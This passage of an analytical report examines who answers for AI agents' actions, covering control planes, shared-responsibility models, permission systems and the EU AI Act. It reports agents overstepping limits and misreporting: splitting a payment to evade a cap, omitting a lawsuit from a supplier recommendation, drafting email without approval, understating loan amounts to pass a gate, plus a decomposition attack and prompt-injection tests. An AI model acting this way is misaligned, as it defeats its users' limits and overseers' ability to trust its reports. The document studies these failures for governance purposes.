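Lin, Ramasamy and colleagues describe the automatic shutdown in *How Airbnb safeguards changes in production*. A controller shows a change to a small share of users, compares them with users who don't have it, and enlarges the share in stages. During the first 24 hours, the controller stops the experiment if any metric falls by more than 20 per cent with an adjusted p-value of at most 0.01, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce such a fall. Airbnb has used the system for over 85 per cent of experiment starts since making it the default, and Lin and colleagues credit it with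 preventing dozens of incidents.

The method requires many users, a comparison group and a change that Airbnb can withdraw. It would suit an agent that answers thousands of customer enquiries, since a company could give the agent 1 per cent of them and monitor complaints. It would do little for the electrician's invoice, because a single payment has no comparison group and the money would be gone before any metric changed.

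Airbnb also relies on people more than Forrester's description suggests. Its Experiment Guardrails system refers doubtful changes to the teams they would affect instead of halting them automatically. According to InfoQ's *Airbnb* (2021), the system flagged about 25 experiments a month, and Airbnb stopped about five of them after review. An automatic halt would also have blocked the 20 or so that reviewers let through each month.

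JPMorgan's practice belongs to model risk management, a banking discipline for models that produce numerical estimates, such as credit scores. A validator can compare those estimates with what later happened. In April 2026 the US bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the office that supervises national banks, excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance is also unenforceable. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes that banks must still manage the risks of agents under the general expectations that apply to them. However, the regulators have not said that the validator's methods apply to agents.

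The comparisons are good evidence for separating the people who build from the people who check, but weak evidence that one company's product can govern another company's closed agent. At both companies, the two groups have the same employer, and Airbnb's system reads Airbnb's own data.

Bain would put the controls in the agent platform, because a rule the platform enforces always applies to every agent on it. This makes enforcement more certain, but the controls don't extend across vendors. A large deployer can get some of both certainty and reach, and Bain expects most companies to adopt a vendor's control plane and add their own controls on top.

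### Who wants a separate control plane

In late February 2026, Forrester polled 47 technology vendors about agent control planes. Seventy-nine per cent recognised them as a meaningful and distinct product category, and 92 per cent had assigned a named manager or team to the work. Forty per cent said buyers were explicitly asking for a control plane or an equivalent.

The poll surveyed vendors, so it measures what they are preparing to sell and can't show how many deployers want the product. Fewer than half of the vendors reported explicit requests. More vendors had put someone in charge of control planes than considered them a distinct category, which could reflect real demand or a fear of being left out.

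The argument for independent oversight also comes largely from companies that sell it. Fiddler says the layer governing agents "cannot be owned by the platforms that build and run them", in an announcement of its inclusion in Forrester's market survey. Airia (2026) announced that it was among the 33 vendors in the same survey. Forrester sells research on the category it helped to define. Companies with large platforms have the opposite interest. Dunlap lists IBM, Salesforce, ServiceNow and Boomi among the vendors offering a layer above everyone's agents, while Microsoft and Oracle build governance into their own products.

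The customer with five messages has the same problem whoever sells the remedy, so these interests don't refute the argument. They do give a deployer reason to ask a vendor to demonstrate its product on another company's agent. Futurum's *Salesforce Stakes Out Multi-Vendor Agent Control Plane* reports that Salesforce's product fully governs only Salesforce's own agents. The product can find and list other vendors' agents, but Salesforce has yet to prove that the product can enforce rules on them.

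### Shared responsibility in the cloud

Companies that rent computing power already share responsibility for security with their provider. Under the *Shared Responsibility Model* of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, AWS looks after everything from the buildings to the software that runs customers' virtual machines. The customer looks after what it puts on those machines, including updates, applications and firewall settings. A customer that rents finished software is responsible for less than one that rents bare machines, but Microsoft says customers are always responsible for their data, devices, accounts and access management.

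A 2017 breach at Deep Root Analytics shows who is to blame under this division. A misconfiguration of the company's Amazon storage exposed 198 million American voter records. According to the security vendor Backslash Security, Amazon's infrastructure was sound and the access controls existed, but the customer hadn't turned them on.

That verdict is fair because the right setting would have kept the records private. But an agent's settings determine much less of what it does. Hydari and Muzaffar (2026) point out in *Redrawing the AI Map* that the same request can lead an agent to call different tools from one run to the next. A correct setting may also fail to achieve its purpose. In another of Forrester's examples, a company caps each payment at $1,000, and an agent with a $5,000 payment to make sends five transfers of $1,000. The customer configured a sensible cap and the platform enforced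 it, so under the cloud model both have done their duty even though the agent sent the full $5,000.

The existing divisions of responsibility also differ on prompt injection. Microsoft takes responsibility for platform-level safeguards but holds customers accountable for mitigating the attacks. CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026), from an industry coalition on AI security, divides responsibility among four parties. In its example, an attacker extracts personal data through a customer-service chatbot. The model provider is responsible for the model's susceptibility and for documenting known weaknesses. The cloud provider is responsible for isolating customers from one another, and the application developer for checking inputs and restricting access to data. The deployer is responsible for classifying the data, deciding which of it the chatbot may reach, and having an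 incident plan.

CoSAI also moves accountability away from the deployer as an agent becomes more autonomous.

| Autonomy level | What people do | Who is accountable for the agent's behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | Do the work or start each action | End user or organisation |
| 2–3 | Approve plans or actively monitor | Application developer |
| 4–5 | Handle exceptions or review afterwards | Application developer and agent platform provider together |

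This scale weakens the case for deployer responsibility where agents act with the least supervision. Even at the top levels, though, the deployer still has to define the agent's boundaries and keep the means to intervene. A company that builds its own agent is also its own application developer. CoSAI tells deployers of fully autonomous agents to demand accountability clauses in their contracts, which suggests that accountability will not move to the provider unless somebody negotiates it. The joint accountability in the last row is also hard to reconcile with CoSAI's principle that each activity should have exactly one accountable party.

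### Rule debt

A deployer can hardly answer for its agents without knowing which rules they follow. In an ordinary accounting system, a rule that two people must approve any payment over $5,000 is part of the software. Someone is responsible for the rule, a log records who changed it, and the software applies it every time. When staff pass the work to an agent, they may write the rule into a prompt instead.

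Hydari and Muzaffar call the result "rule debt", the hidden governance burden that builds up as an organisation's decision rules move out of formal systems and into informal instructions to agents. The name extends "technical debt", programmers' term for the later rework that a shortcut creates. Eventually the organisation has to find the scattered rules, decide who owns them, test them and reconcile them with official policy.

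Suppose three employees each write a prompt for an agent that pays suppliers. One says that payments over $5,000 need a second approval, another says that "large payments" do, and the third forgets to mention approval. The company then lowers the limit to $3,000 and changes the setting in its accounting system, but nobody updates the prompts because nobody has a list of them. If an agent using the first prompt pays $4,000 without a second approval, the company is responsible for a payment made under a rule it thought it had replaced.

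Rule debt arises because a company can hand over work without handing over responsibility for it. Hydari and Muzaffar say that whether responsibility can follow the work depends on how hard the result is to check and whether anyone else can take on the obligation to answer for it. Figures read off standard forms are easy to check, and a supplier can guarantee their accuracy, but a lawyer remains responsible for a brief she files even if outside software has correctly verified every citation. Rule debt builds up when a company hands out work like the lawyer's as if responsibility for it could be transferred too.

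The paper is theoretical and doesn't measure how much rule debt companies have. The study of CLAUDE.md files gives an indication from programming, where very few written security rules matched a built-in control. A developer could help by keeping a history of every instruction and showing when two conflict, but only the deployer can say which instructions are still its policy.

### When one agent hands work to another

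Authority can change as it passes between agents, even if nobody attacks them. In *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Tallam (2026) uses a chain in which a coordinating agent splits up a request, agents A and B retrieve data, and agent C combines the results. Suppose a sales manager asks which customers are likely to leave. Agent A reads the support tickets and agent B reads the payment records. The manager is allowed to open every ticket, but only her own region's payment records.

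If B uses its own account, which can read all payments, she will receive information she couldn't have opened herself, so the handover will have widened her authority. If B instead refuses requests from anyone whose rights it can't confirm, and the coordinating agent hasn't passed on her identity, she won't get even her own region's records, which she has the right to see.

Agent C adds a further difficulty, because the tickets may mention an illness and the payment records may show missed instalments. Together they identify customers who are ill and short of money, and nobody gave the manager permission to compile such a list. Checking A's and B's access separately would not reveal this. Tallam cites an attack that splits a legitimate request into subtasks that are each harmless but together break security policy. It succeeded 71 per cent of the time across 14 business scenarios.

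Permissions can also expire too slowly. Suppose that the company withdraws B's access halfway through the task, but B holds a token, or temporary digital pass, that remains valid for another T seconds. If B performs v operations a second, it can carry out up to

v × T

operations that it no longer has permission for. At ten operations a second and five minutes, that is 3,000. Tallam describes a proposal to limit a token by number of uses, so that the total can't exceed a fixed n however fast the agent works.

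Tallam proposes checking authority at every retrieval, handover and combination of results. The deployer is well placed to do this if all the agents run on its own systems, since it created their accounts and connected them, but not if B belongs to a supplier. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) observes that the components governing an agent's behaviour come from different parties, and that one party rarely controls them all. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) finds that when agents trigger one another, responsibility spreads across owners, users and designers and is hard to attribute clearly.

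The Cloud Security Alliance's *Agent Shared Security and Safety Responsibility Model (Agent 3SRM)* (2026) assigns ultimate accountability for everything an agent does to an "Agent Owner", who cannot delegate that accountability. It also defines how accountability works when the agent calls on other agents. This gives a harmed customer somebody to complain to, but naming an owner does not by itself let the owner see what a supplier's agent did.

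### Answering for an agent nobody can inspect

A deployer that buys an agent usually can't examine it. Forrester's Leslie Joseph, who also argued for outside oversight, acknowledged in August 2026 that a buyer has no control over a third-party agent's code, prompts or reasoning. The buyer receives a description of what the agent can do and claims about how it behaves, but no evidence of what produces that behaviour. Bain adds that a supplier may change a tool or a model without notice, and the deployer inherits any new weakness.

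People who oversee an agent from outside its platform see only the information that leaves the platform. In one of Forrester's examples, an agent must refer its choice of supplier to a procurement manager. It reports that the supplier has the lowest price, the fastest delivery and an existing relationship with the company, but leaves out a pending lawsuit and a failed quality audit. The manager approves the choice, and the log shows that the company followed its procedure.

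A deployer can prevent some failures without looking inside the agent. It can stop the five transfers of $1,000 by tying each payment to an invoice number and allowing only one payment per invoice. OpenAI advises companies to place controls as close as possible to the effect they limit. It is reasonable to hold a deployer responsible for harms that pass through a checkpoint it owns, such as its payment system, even if the agent is closed.

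Other remedies have greater drawbacks or need the developer's help. A control layer can draw up the plan itself and give the agent one approved step at a time, but Forrester notes that this removes the ability that justified buying the agent. The agent can instead submit its plan for checking before it acts, but only if the developer exposes the plan. Forrester argues that developers would have a clear incentive to expose plans if control planes began to restrict agents whose plans are hidden more tightly.

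The office manager's twelve-person firm is less able than a large company to use any of these remedies. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) observes that deployers are often smaller and less technically capable than developers, although they adapt the model for the settings where harm occurs. It argues that placing the whole burden on any one party makes that party liable for matters outside its knowledge and control. The firm could have checked the electrician's account number, but it could not have discovered that a model update had made the agent more likely to accept a forged invoice.

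### People with no organisation behind them

Many people use agents privately, with no employer to choose the connectors, keep the logs or absorb a loss. CoSAI's tables put "End User/Organization" in a single column and make it accountable for managing identities and access. Unlike a bank, a pensioner with a shopping agent on her phone has no department to do this.

*Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (2026) examined terms of service and found that they treat an agent's behaviour as an extension of the user's intent. Under these terms, the user owns the output and is responsible for it, however much the agent did on its own.

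A supporter of deployer responsibility can reply that the company offering a consumer agent is the deployer, because it runs the service and decides which tools the agent can reach. This reading is sensible, but in most cases it makes the developer responsible for consumer agents. It also loses the advantage of holding deployers responsible, since the pensioner, not the company, knows which of her accounts holds her rent money.

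## The case for letting users set the limits

The pensioner with the shopping agent also knows how much she can afford to lose to a mistaken order and how much she minds interruptions. The agent acts in her name, so the shop charges her card and delivers to her door. People who favour user control conclude that she should decide what the agent may do without asking, because the right limit depends on the person and the situation.

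*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) gives a passport example that shows how a product-level policy fails some users. Suppose a developer lets its agent send passport details only to the websites of recognised airlines. A traveller who books through a small specialist agency can't use the agent for that booking. Another traveller doesn't want the agent to send her passport details to anyone, but the rule still lets it send them to airlines. The developer can't satisfy both by editing the list, since adding the specialist agency would help the first traveller and make things worse for the second.

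A user-level policy could serve both travellers, but only if users may loosen the developer's rule as well as tighten it. Tightening is simple to arrange. If the developer, the employer and the user each set an amount that the agent may spend without asking, the agent can apply the lowest:

L = min(L_developer, L_employer, L_user)

That would satisfy the second traveller but not the first, who needs the developer's rule to be a default she can change. Letting users loosen a limit is harder to defend when somebody else would bear the loss. The office manager spends her firm's money, so her employer has good reason to set a ceiling. Michael and Roesner likewise note that a customer-service agent can't let customers decide what it may do for them, because some would use it for fraud.

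People disagree about these limits. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 205 people in the United States decided which of their data an AI assistant could share. Their answers on passport documents had a standard deviation of 0.485, close to the 0.5 that an even split between yes and no would give. For music listening history it was 0.125, so nearly everyone gave the same answer. A single rule for everyone would do little harm for music history, but for passports it would overrule a large minority.

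For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 59 per cent said they would never give an agent access to email or other personal information. The office manager's agent needs that access first. Twenty-three per cent said they would never let an agent delete anything, while 21 per cent said they approve requests by default.

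### Six ways to state a limit

Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 systems from 2024 to 2026 that set an agent's limits separately for each user. Eight came from peer-reviewed publications, twelve came from preprints, and one was open-source software without a paper. The researchers had started with 30 candidates and dropped those that concerned models without tools, offered only product-level limits, or described no concrete system. They classified each system by how the user states a policy, how the system turns it into an internal rule, and how it enforces that rule.

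Suppose the pensioner wants to tell her agent, "Never spend over 50 dollars without asking." The table shows to what extent each system would let her set this limit. AC4A appears in two rows because it accepts both plain language and menu choices.

| How the user states a policy | Systems | What happens to her sentence |
|---|---|---|
| No statement; the system works from her request and its context | 5 | She has nowhere to enter it, and the system may guess a limit from "buy printer ink" |
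| Plain language | 6 | She enters it as it stands, and something has to interpret it |
| Security labels, which separate private from public information | 3 | A label has no place for an amount |
| A fixed menu, such as "always", "once" or "never" | 5 | She loses the amount and can have a question before every purchase or before none |
| Structured rules | 2 | She can state the amount if she can write the required format |
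| Program code | 1 | She can state anything that she can program |

Sharma and Grossman (2026) acknowledge in *AC4A* that their system has the problem with amounts. To let an agent check out only when the price is below $200, an application would have to define "checkout" and "checkout under 200 USD" as separate items, so a shop's programmers would have to guess every limit a customer might choose. Sharma and Grossman plan to add comparisons so that users can enter an amount themselves.

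Program code gives the user the most freedom. A rule in *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) has a trigger, a check and a response. For the pensioner, the trigger would be a purchase, the check would compare the price with $50, and the response would be to ask her. In the paper's example, a user tells an agent to send $100 to Bob. Bob is her son and she pays him regularly, so the rule asks for confirmation only if the recipient is not a family member. A flat $50 limit would interrupt the payment to the son and allow a $40 payment to a different Bob, so a system could follow the pensioner's sentence exactly and still not do what she wants.

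### From a sentence to a rule

Nine of the 21 systems use the policy as the user entered it, and two convert it by a fixed procedure. Four have an AI model translate it, and seven have a model predict the policy from the user's request, the context or past decisions. Some systems combine these methods.

*IronCurtain* (Provos, 2026) describes a personal assistant whose user writes a "constitution" in plain English. The software compiles it into rules that allow an action, deny it or refer it to a person. In one example, the user permits all local operations in Git, a program that tracks versions of files, and requires approval for the rest. The compiled policy allows ten named commands and refers four others to a person, including the one that sends files to a remote server. The user can read this list and spot a command in the wrong group.

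The pensioner's sentence is harder to translate because she left several questions open. Fifty dollars could be the limit for each purchase or for a day's total. The price might or might not include delivery, and a free trial might turn into a $60 subscription. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, present a system called FORGE that uses Datalog, a language of logical rules. In Datalog, her sentence might become:

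Deny(a) :- Purchase(a), amount(a) > 50, not HasApproval(a)

FORGE would then block an action a if it is a purchase, costs more than 50 and has no approval. The rule is precise, but the translator has decided that the limit applies to each purchase. An agent could buy three items at $40 each without asking. To limit the daily total, the second condition would have to be

spent_today + amount(a) > 50

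HasApproval also has to refer to this particular purchase, or her consent to a $60 coat might cover a $600 television.

Palumbo and colleagues say the translation has no formal guarantee, since a model may omit a condition, misstate one or add a rule that nobody requested. They recommend checking that every requirement has a rule and that every rule comes from a requirement. These checks would catch a missing spending rule, but they might not reveal that the pensioner meant a daily total, because she didn't say so.

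Omissions are also hard for a user to notice, because a missing rule produces no prompt. When Wang and colleagues used OpenAI's o1 model to write rules for agents that operate robots, about 96 per cent of the rules' warnings were correct, but the rules missed 29 per cent of the hazards. Those figures are from 2025, and OpenAI has since released better models. A better model would probably miss fewer hazards, but the pensioner would still have to explain what she meant.

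*ActPlane* (2026) proposes that the agent write the concrete rules because it knows the details of the task. The operating system would enforce them, and the agent could not weaken limits set by a higher authority. This saves the user work, but the agent then interprets the limits on its own conduct.

### Checking the amount

Twelve of the systems that Michael and Roesner surveyed use what they call deterministic enforcement, in which ordinary program code applies the rules and gives the same answer each time. Three systems have an AI model judge whether an action complies, and four rely on enforcement code that a model writes, either for each request or in advance. Three ask the user to decide during the task. One depends on checks supplied by the tool provider, and another relies on the agent itself to comply.

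If a $70 kettle were over the user's limit, ordinary code would reliably block the purchase, provided the check received the price as the number 70. An AI judge would probably block it too, but might treat "get me a good one" as permission to spend more. Anthropic found the same fault in its own reviewer, which sometimes read consent into a user's words when the user hadn't given it.

But a fixed check depends on the number it receives. *Janus* (2026) tested a payment gate that checked the loan amount the model declared against the agent's limit. In two sets of tests where a simulated decision-maker approved everything, the gate refused all 41 loans that the model declared above the limit, but paid seven others because the model had declared less than the applicant requested. The pensioner's limit would fail in the same way if the agent left delivery out of the price it reported.

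AC4A has a similar weakness because even a sound limit set by the user depends on each application to report accurately what an action will touch. If a calendar application reports that a request covers January when it also reads half of February, AC4A checks only for permission to read January.

Strict enforcement can also prevent useful work. Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE on AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injection attacks. Adding FORGE to a prompt-based defence reduced the attack success rate from 14.1 to 0.9 per cent, but completion of ordinary tasks fell from 83.7 to 62.5 per cent. Some users would accept that trade-off for their bank account but not for their holiday plans, which is a reason to let them choose.

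### Effort, formal rules and reliable checks

Michael and Roesner compared the 21 proposals on three aims. Twelve reduce the effort of stating a policy, eleven base their rules on an established formal method, and twelve enforce them deterministically. They conclude that no system fully combines all three. In their view, AC4A and a system called Prudentia come closest, but AC4A's designers haven't worked out its formal basis, and Prudentia asks the user too many questions.

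Their own lists, however, place FORGE under all three headings. The conclusion can still hold if "fully" includes translating the user's words, because FORGE's guarantee begins only after that step. To get the guarantee, the pensioner would have to learn Datalog and write the rule in it. If she types a sentence instead, she has no guarantee that the rule matches it.

Most proposals also don't clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later. Only six do, and two of those allow changes only between sessions. Under either of those two, the pensioner would have to end her agent's shopping session before she could lower her limit to $30.

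### Constant questions or hidden answers

Commercial agents are better at letting users change permissions, but Michael and Roesner found other problems when they examined five of them in late May and early June 2026. The five were the chatbots Claude and ChatGPT, connected to a test Gmail account; the desktop agents Claude Cowork and Codex, with access to a local folder; and ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a remote browser. Using new accounts in a clean environment, they tried tasks under each available setting, then withdrew access and tried again.

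Four of the five relied at least partly on approval prompts. ChatGPT's chat mode asked about every action that required permission, and Michael and Roesner found no way to turn the prompts off or approve actions in advance. A shopping agent that worked this way would ask the pensioner to approve a three-dollar light bulb. ChatGPT's agent mode, by contrast, offered no permission settings for the remote browser and used Gmail there without asking.

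Claude sometimes created an email draft without asking, even when the user had set drafts to "Needs approval". The browser's log marked the action as requiring no approval. When asked why, Claude said it had inferred permission from the request. Michael and Roesner reproduced the behaviour at least three times in June and July and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July. An unsent draft does little harm, but a user who wanted to be asked every time had no way to ensure it, because the only other settings were "Always allow" and "Blocked".

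In Cowork, users could not withdraw access to a folder once they had granted it. A new session started without the permission, but an old session remained in the history and still had access if someone reopened it. Codex had a visible switch for its automated reviewer, but the switch applied to every tool in the session, so users couldn't let the reviewer approve routine actions while making the decisions about one sensitive tool themselves.

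All five products are closed, so the researchers had to infer how they worked from menus, results and, in Claude's case, browser logs. They attribute the unapproved draft to an automated reviewer, but a fixed exemption for drafts could have produced the same log entry, and Claude's own explanation doesn't establish which it was. In either case, the setting's behavior didn't match its name.

The walkthroughs also covered only a few tasks in two companies' products, which can change from one week to the next. Anthropic has since made automated review the default in most of its apps. The findings are good evidence of what users could see and change in mid-2026, but weaker evidence of why the agents behaved as they did.

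### Predicting the user's answer

An assistant that learned the pensioner's preferences might spare her most of the questions without imposing someone else's limits. To test the idea, Wu and colleagues showed each participant 20 scenarios in which an assistant might share personal data. For each one, participants could choose "always", "yes, but ask me next time", "no, but ask me next time" or "never". Five scenarios included data that was unnecessary for the task.

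Participants' choices varied widely by subject and tool. On average, they chose "always" for 56 per cent of entertainment data but only 22 per cent of financial data. In travel, they gave standing permission for 44 per cent of requests involving a calendar and 18 per cent of those involving cloud storage, where the assistant would be fetching passport scans and visa records. Older participants gave fewer standing permissions, and those familiar with AI gave more. When the assistant asked for unnecessary data, the share of participants who never chose "always" rose from 17 to 26 per cent.

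Wu and colleagues then built a model to predict these choices. It gives a language model the user's profile and earlier decisions, along with suggestions based on people who have made similar choices. The results depend on how much information the model has and how often it has to answer.

| Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All requests, with the user's full decision history | 85.1% |
| Only the 25.9% of requests on which the model was most confident | 94.4% |
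| All requests, with no decision history | 66.9% |
| All requests, with history from one to four earlier queries | 77.7% |

These scores cover only the "always" and "never" answers, and 69 per cent of those were "always". A program that approved everything would have beaten the model without history, although it would have shared everything that participants refused to share. Even with full history, the model would have shared about 15 per cent of the data they had refused. Its accuracy was only 59 per cent on payment details, and 49 per cent for one participant whose choices varied widely by subject. People whose choices vary this much have the most to gain from setting their own limits.

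A model that predicts permissions can override a user's decision to be asked. Participants chose "always" for an average of 34 per cent of the data and "never" for 11 per cent. For the remaining 55 per cent, they told the assistant to ask again.

The argument for prediction is stronger when the user has given a standing instruction. If the pensioner has told the agent that it may always reorder cat food, she has arguably approved a new brand too. Wu and colleagues also intend to let users reject predictions and revoke permissions. But their model draws partly on other people's choices, and a user's own history can also be misleading. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may come from fatigue or a deadline. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) notes that a rule derived from one decision may not fit a later case. Its experiment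 also found that user-written rules alone did not protect users better.

It seems fair to treat a prediction as the user's decision if she agreed to delegate that kind of choice and can see the prediction and reverse it before it does any harm. A payment that leaves her account at once fails the last condition. If she never agreed to the delegation, the prediction is the developer's guess, and logging it as "approved by user" would make her responsible for a request she never saw.

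### What a legible design would show

Users can hardly set sensible limits if they can't see which ones already apply. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 58 per cent of respondents wanted lasting records of what the agent had done, and 56 per cent wanted finer control over permissions or resources. One interviewee asked for a permanent place to see which permissions were active. The table outlines what the pensioner's agent could show her when it finds a $64 kettle, and who would have to provide the information.

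| Element | What she would see | Who has to provide it |
|---|---|---|
| Limits in force | "Ask before spending over $50 in a day, including delivery" | Agent developer |
| Who set each limit | "You set this on 3 May", or "The app's maker set this and you cannot change it" | Agent developer, and any employer that adds limits |
| Consequence of the action | The full price, the seller, the account and any later charges | The shop, through the agent |
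| Whether she can undo it | "You can cancel until the shop sends the order" | The shop and the payment service |
| Record afterwards | What the agent bought, which limit applied, who approved it and the shop's receipt | Agent developer and shop |

Some of this exists in prototypes. Sharma and Grossman's dashboard lists active permissions, can restate them in plain English, and logs which permission allowed or blocked each action. But a list of permissions may not be enough. If a user grants access to a calendar for October and then for the whole year, removing the October permission changes nothing, because the wider one still covers it. Permissions in this prototype also last until someone removes them, so an agent allowed to change one appointment could later use that permission to delete another on the same day. A legible display would have to show what the agent can do now, including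 anything still allowed from earlier tasks.

Approval prompts rarely tell users whether they can undo an action. Salerno and colleagues recommend that prompts state whether and how the user can undo the action, and warn more strongly when the user can't. They consider the type of action alone a poor guide to how serious an action is, since deleting a file with a backup is much less serious than making a permanent change to the system.

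The display also has to make clear what a refusal covers. One of their interviewees refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and continued the task another way. He could not tell whether the new approach respected his refusals. The pensioner might likewise refuse a $64 kettle and then find that the agent had bought the base and the jug separately. She needs separate ways to refuse that one purchase and to tell the agent not to buy a kettle at all.

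*Janus* sets a demanding standard for the agent's record, which should show what the agent did, why and on whose authority, and prove that nobody wrote it afterwards. A complete record could still be unreadable. Forty-two per cent of Salerno and colleagues' respondents sometimes skim or skip the agent's displayed reasoning because they are tired, short of time or overwhelmed by the amount of it. The pensioner's record should therefore open with purchases, unusual actions and anything she can still cancel, with the full log available for when something has gone wrong.

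## The case for assigning responsibility by law

If the pensioner's agent buys the wrong kettle, even a perfect record of the purchase won't establish who has to bear the cost. The shop can reply that it filled a valid order, the company behind the agent can point to the permission she gave, and the company behind the model can say it never had a contract with her. Supporters of legislation argue that as long as the parties can choose their own answers, each will choose one that leaves the loss with somebody else, and that only a rule binding them all can settle the dispute.

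### What contracts leave open

Contracts already divide responsibility for agents, but vendors write most of them, and their terms of service tend to treat anything an agent does as intended by the user. A bank may be able to negotiate better terms, but a firm of twelve people has to accept the standard ones or do without the agent. According to *Regulating AI Agents*, American software companies have in some settings shifted risk management onto end users, which works badly when those users have no practical control.

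A contract also binds only the parties to it. Suppose the office manager's agent, while clearing her inbox, forwards a customer's medical letter to a stranger. The customer never agreed to Anthropic's terms for the agent, so those terms can't determine who is responsible to the customer. A court or a legislature has to do that. Voluntary technical standards likewise bind only the companies that adopt them.

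Legislators can assign responsibility through regulation or liability. A regulation imposes duties in advance and lets an authority punish a company that breaches them, even if nobody has been hurt. A liability rule determines who pays after a harm. *AB 316* (Office of Senate Floor Analyses, 2025), a briefing on a Californian bill, gives the usual argument for liability, which is that a company that may have to pay for careless design, testing or deployment has a financial reason to take care. This is the "cheapest cost avoider" argument again, but a legislature can place the cost on a party that would never have accepted it in a contract.

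### Three roles in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, mainly regulates conduct. Lawmakers proposed it in 2021, before agents were widely used, but *Regulating AI Agents* concludes that most agents meet the Act's definition of an AI system. The Act divides duties among three roles.

| Role | Who holds it in the inbox example | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose model | Anthropic, for Claude | Document the model and inform companies that build on it; for the most capable models, also assess and reduce "systemic" risks |
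| Provider of an AI system | Anthropic, for Cowork | If the system is high-risk: manage its risks, make it accurate and robust, design it for human oversight, write instructions |
| Deployer | The twelve-person firm | If the system is high-risk: follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, monitor it, keep logs |

Google and Intuit, which run the mail and bookkeeping services, hold none of these roles when they only supply tools to someone else's agent. *Regulating AI Agents* considers this perhaps the hardest part of the problem, because an agent's tools largely determine what harm it can do. The Act relies on contracts between system providers and their suppliers to fill the gap. The EU's AI Office may draft model terms for these contracts, but nobody has to use them.

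The pensioner has no role either. The Act defines a deployer as a person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority, but excludes personal, non-professional use. She therefore has none of a deployer's duties and no right to the instructions a deployer receives.

Most of the demanding duties apply only to high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, or if its provider intends it for one of eight listed areas, which include education, employment and the administration of justice. Clearing an inbox and paying an electrician do not obviously fall under any of these areas. If the office manager asks the same agent to rank the job applications in her inbox, that task falls under employment.

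Whether a system is high-risk under the Act depends on the provider's intended use, which is hard to pin down for an agent that can do almost any office work. Under draft guidelines that the European Commission published in May 2026, a general-purpose system counts as high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses in the instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer alone is not enough if the other materials suggest such uses. Even ordinary AI is hard to classify. In a 2023 study cited in *Regulating AI Agents*, experts could not conclusively classify nearly 40 per cent of 106 use cases.

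Under an amendment adopted in June 2026, a customer also takes on a provider's duties if it changes a system's intended purpose so that the system becomes high-risk. The original provider must then supply technical documentation, disclose known failure modes and give access for testing. But it owes none of this if it "clearly specified" that customers should not adapt the system for high-risk use. If Anthropic's terms contained such a sentence and the firm turned the agent into a recruitment system anyway, the firm's twelve people could have a provider's duties but no right to the information needed to carry them out. Here the Act lets a vendor's wording decide the outcome, which is the problem that supporters of legislation wanted to solve.

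### Who receives the instructions

Article 13 requires providers of high-risk systems to give deployers comprehensible instructions, including information about how well the system performs. Article 14 requires providers to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is running. The provider can build oversight measures into the product or specify them for the deployer to carry out. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, spot anomalies, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it.

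Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the instructions, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. *Regulating AI Agents* finds a gap between these articles because the provider must specify oversight measures, but the deployer has no clear obligation to put them in place.

The instructions therefore go to the firm. If the firm makes the office manager the overseer, Article 14 requires that the product enable her to understand and stop the agent. If the firm gives that role to its owner, she could answer approval prompts all day without any right to see the instructions. The firm would still have to support her "AI literacy", a duty that the June amendment rewrote, but she would not learn from general training which connector can create a mail filter.

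Some people affected by an AI system have stronger rights to information than the person using it. Deployers must tell people when certain systems are used on them, and under Article 86 they must explain a high-risk system's part in a decision with legal or similarly significant effects. A job applicant whom the agent helped to reject could ask for that explanation, but the office manager who gave the agent the task could not, because the decision wasn't about her. Neither right would give her a list of the agent's current limits or show her who set them.

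*Regulating AI Agents* also doubts that Article 14 can work as written for agents. The article assumes that a person can follow what the system is doing in real time and halt or reverse it. A stop button must bring the agent to "a safe state", but there may be no safe state left once the electrician's money has reached a thief.

### Postponed duties and a small enforcer

None of the three articles binds anyone yet. The EU has postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for systems in the listed areas, such as employment, and to 2 August 2028 for those that fall under existing product-safety law. A main reason was that the technical standards explaining how to comply were late. The postponement doesn't cover the separate duties of model providers.

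When the high-risk duties apply, the office manager's firm will not be able to sue under the Act, which gives individuals and companies no right of action. It could complain to a national market surveillance authority, which can demand documents, order corrections, restrict or withdraw a product, and impose fines. None of these measures would return the stolen payment, and anyone who wants compensation has to rely on other law.

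Because Anthropic makes both the model and the agent, the June amendment gives the main supervisory role to the AI Office in Brussels. The Office had about 125 staff in late 2025, in six units, only two of which deal with the rules for agents. *Regulating AI Agents* compares it with METR, a research group that evaluates AI models and employs about 30 people for a much narrower range of work. The Office offered senior technical staff $52,000 to $109,000, while METR offered engineers $200,000 to $340,000. Companies have less reason to change their products to meet a binding rule if the regulator can't tell whether they have complied.

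### Software as a product

*Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska et al., 2026) notes that the EU's revised Product Liability Directive lets courts treat software, including AI systems, as a product under no-fault liability rules. To get compensation, an injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The directive applies, through national laws, to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

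The directive also accounts for the control that a software company keeps after a sale. A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when the product left its hands. Under the directive, that defence fails if the defect came from an update within the manufacturer's control, or from the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe. An agent developer that uses its own servers to weaken a default setting could be liable for a defect that did not exist on the day the customer signed up.

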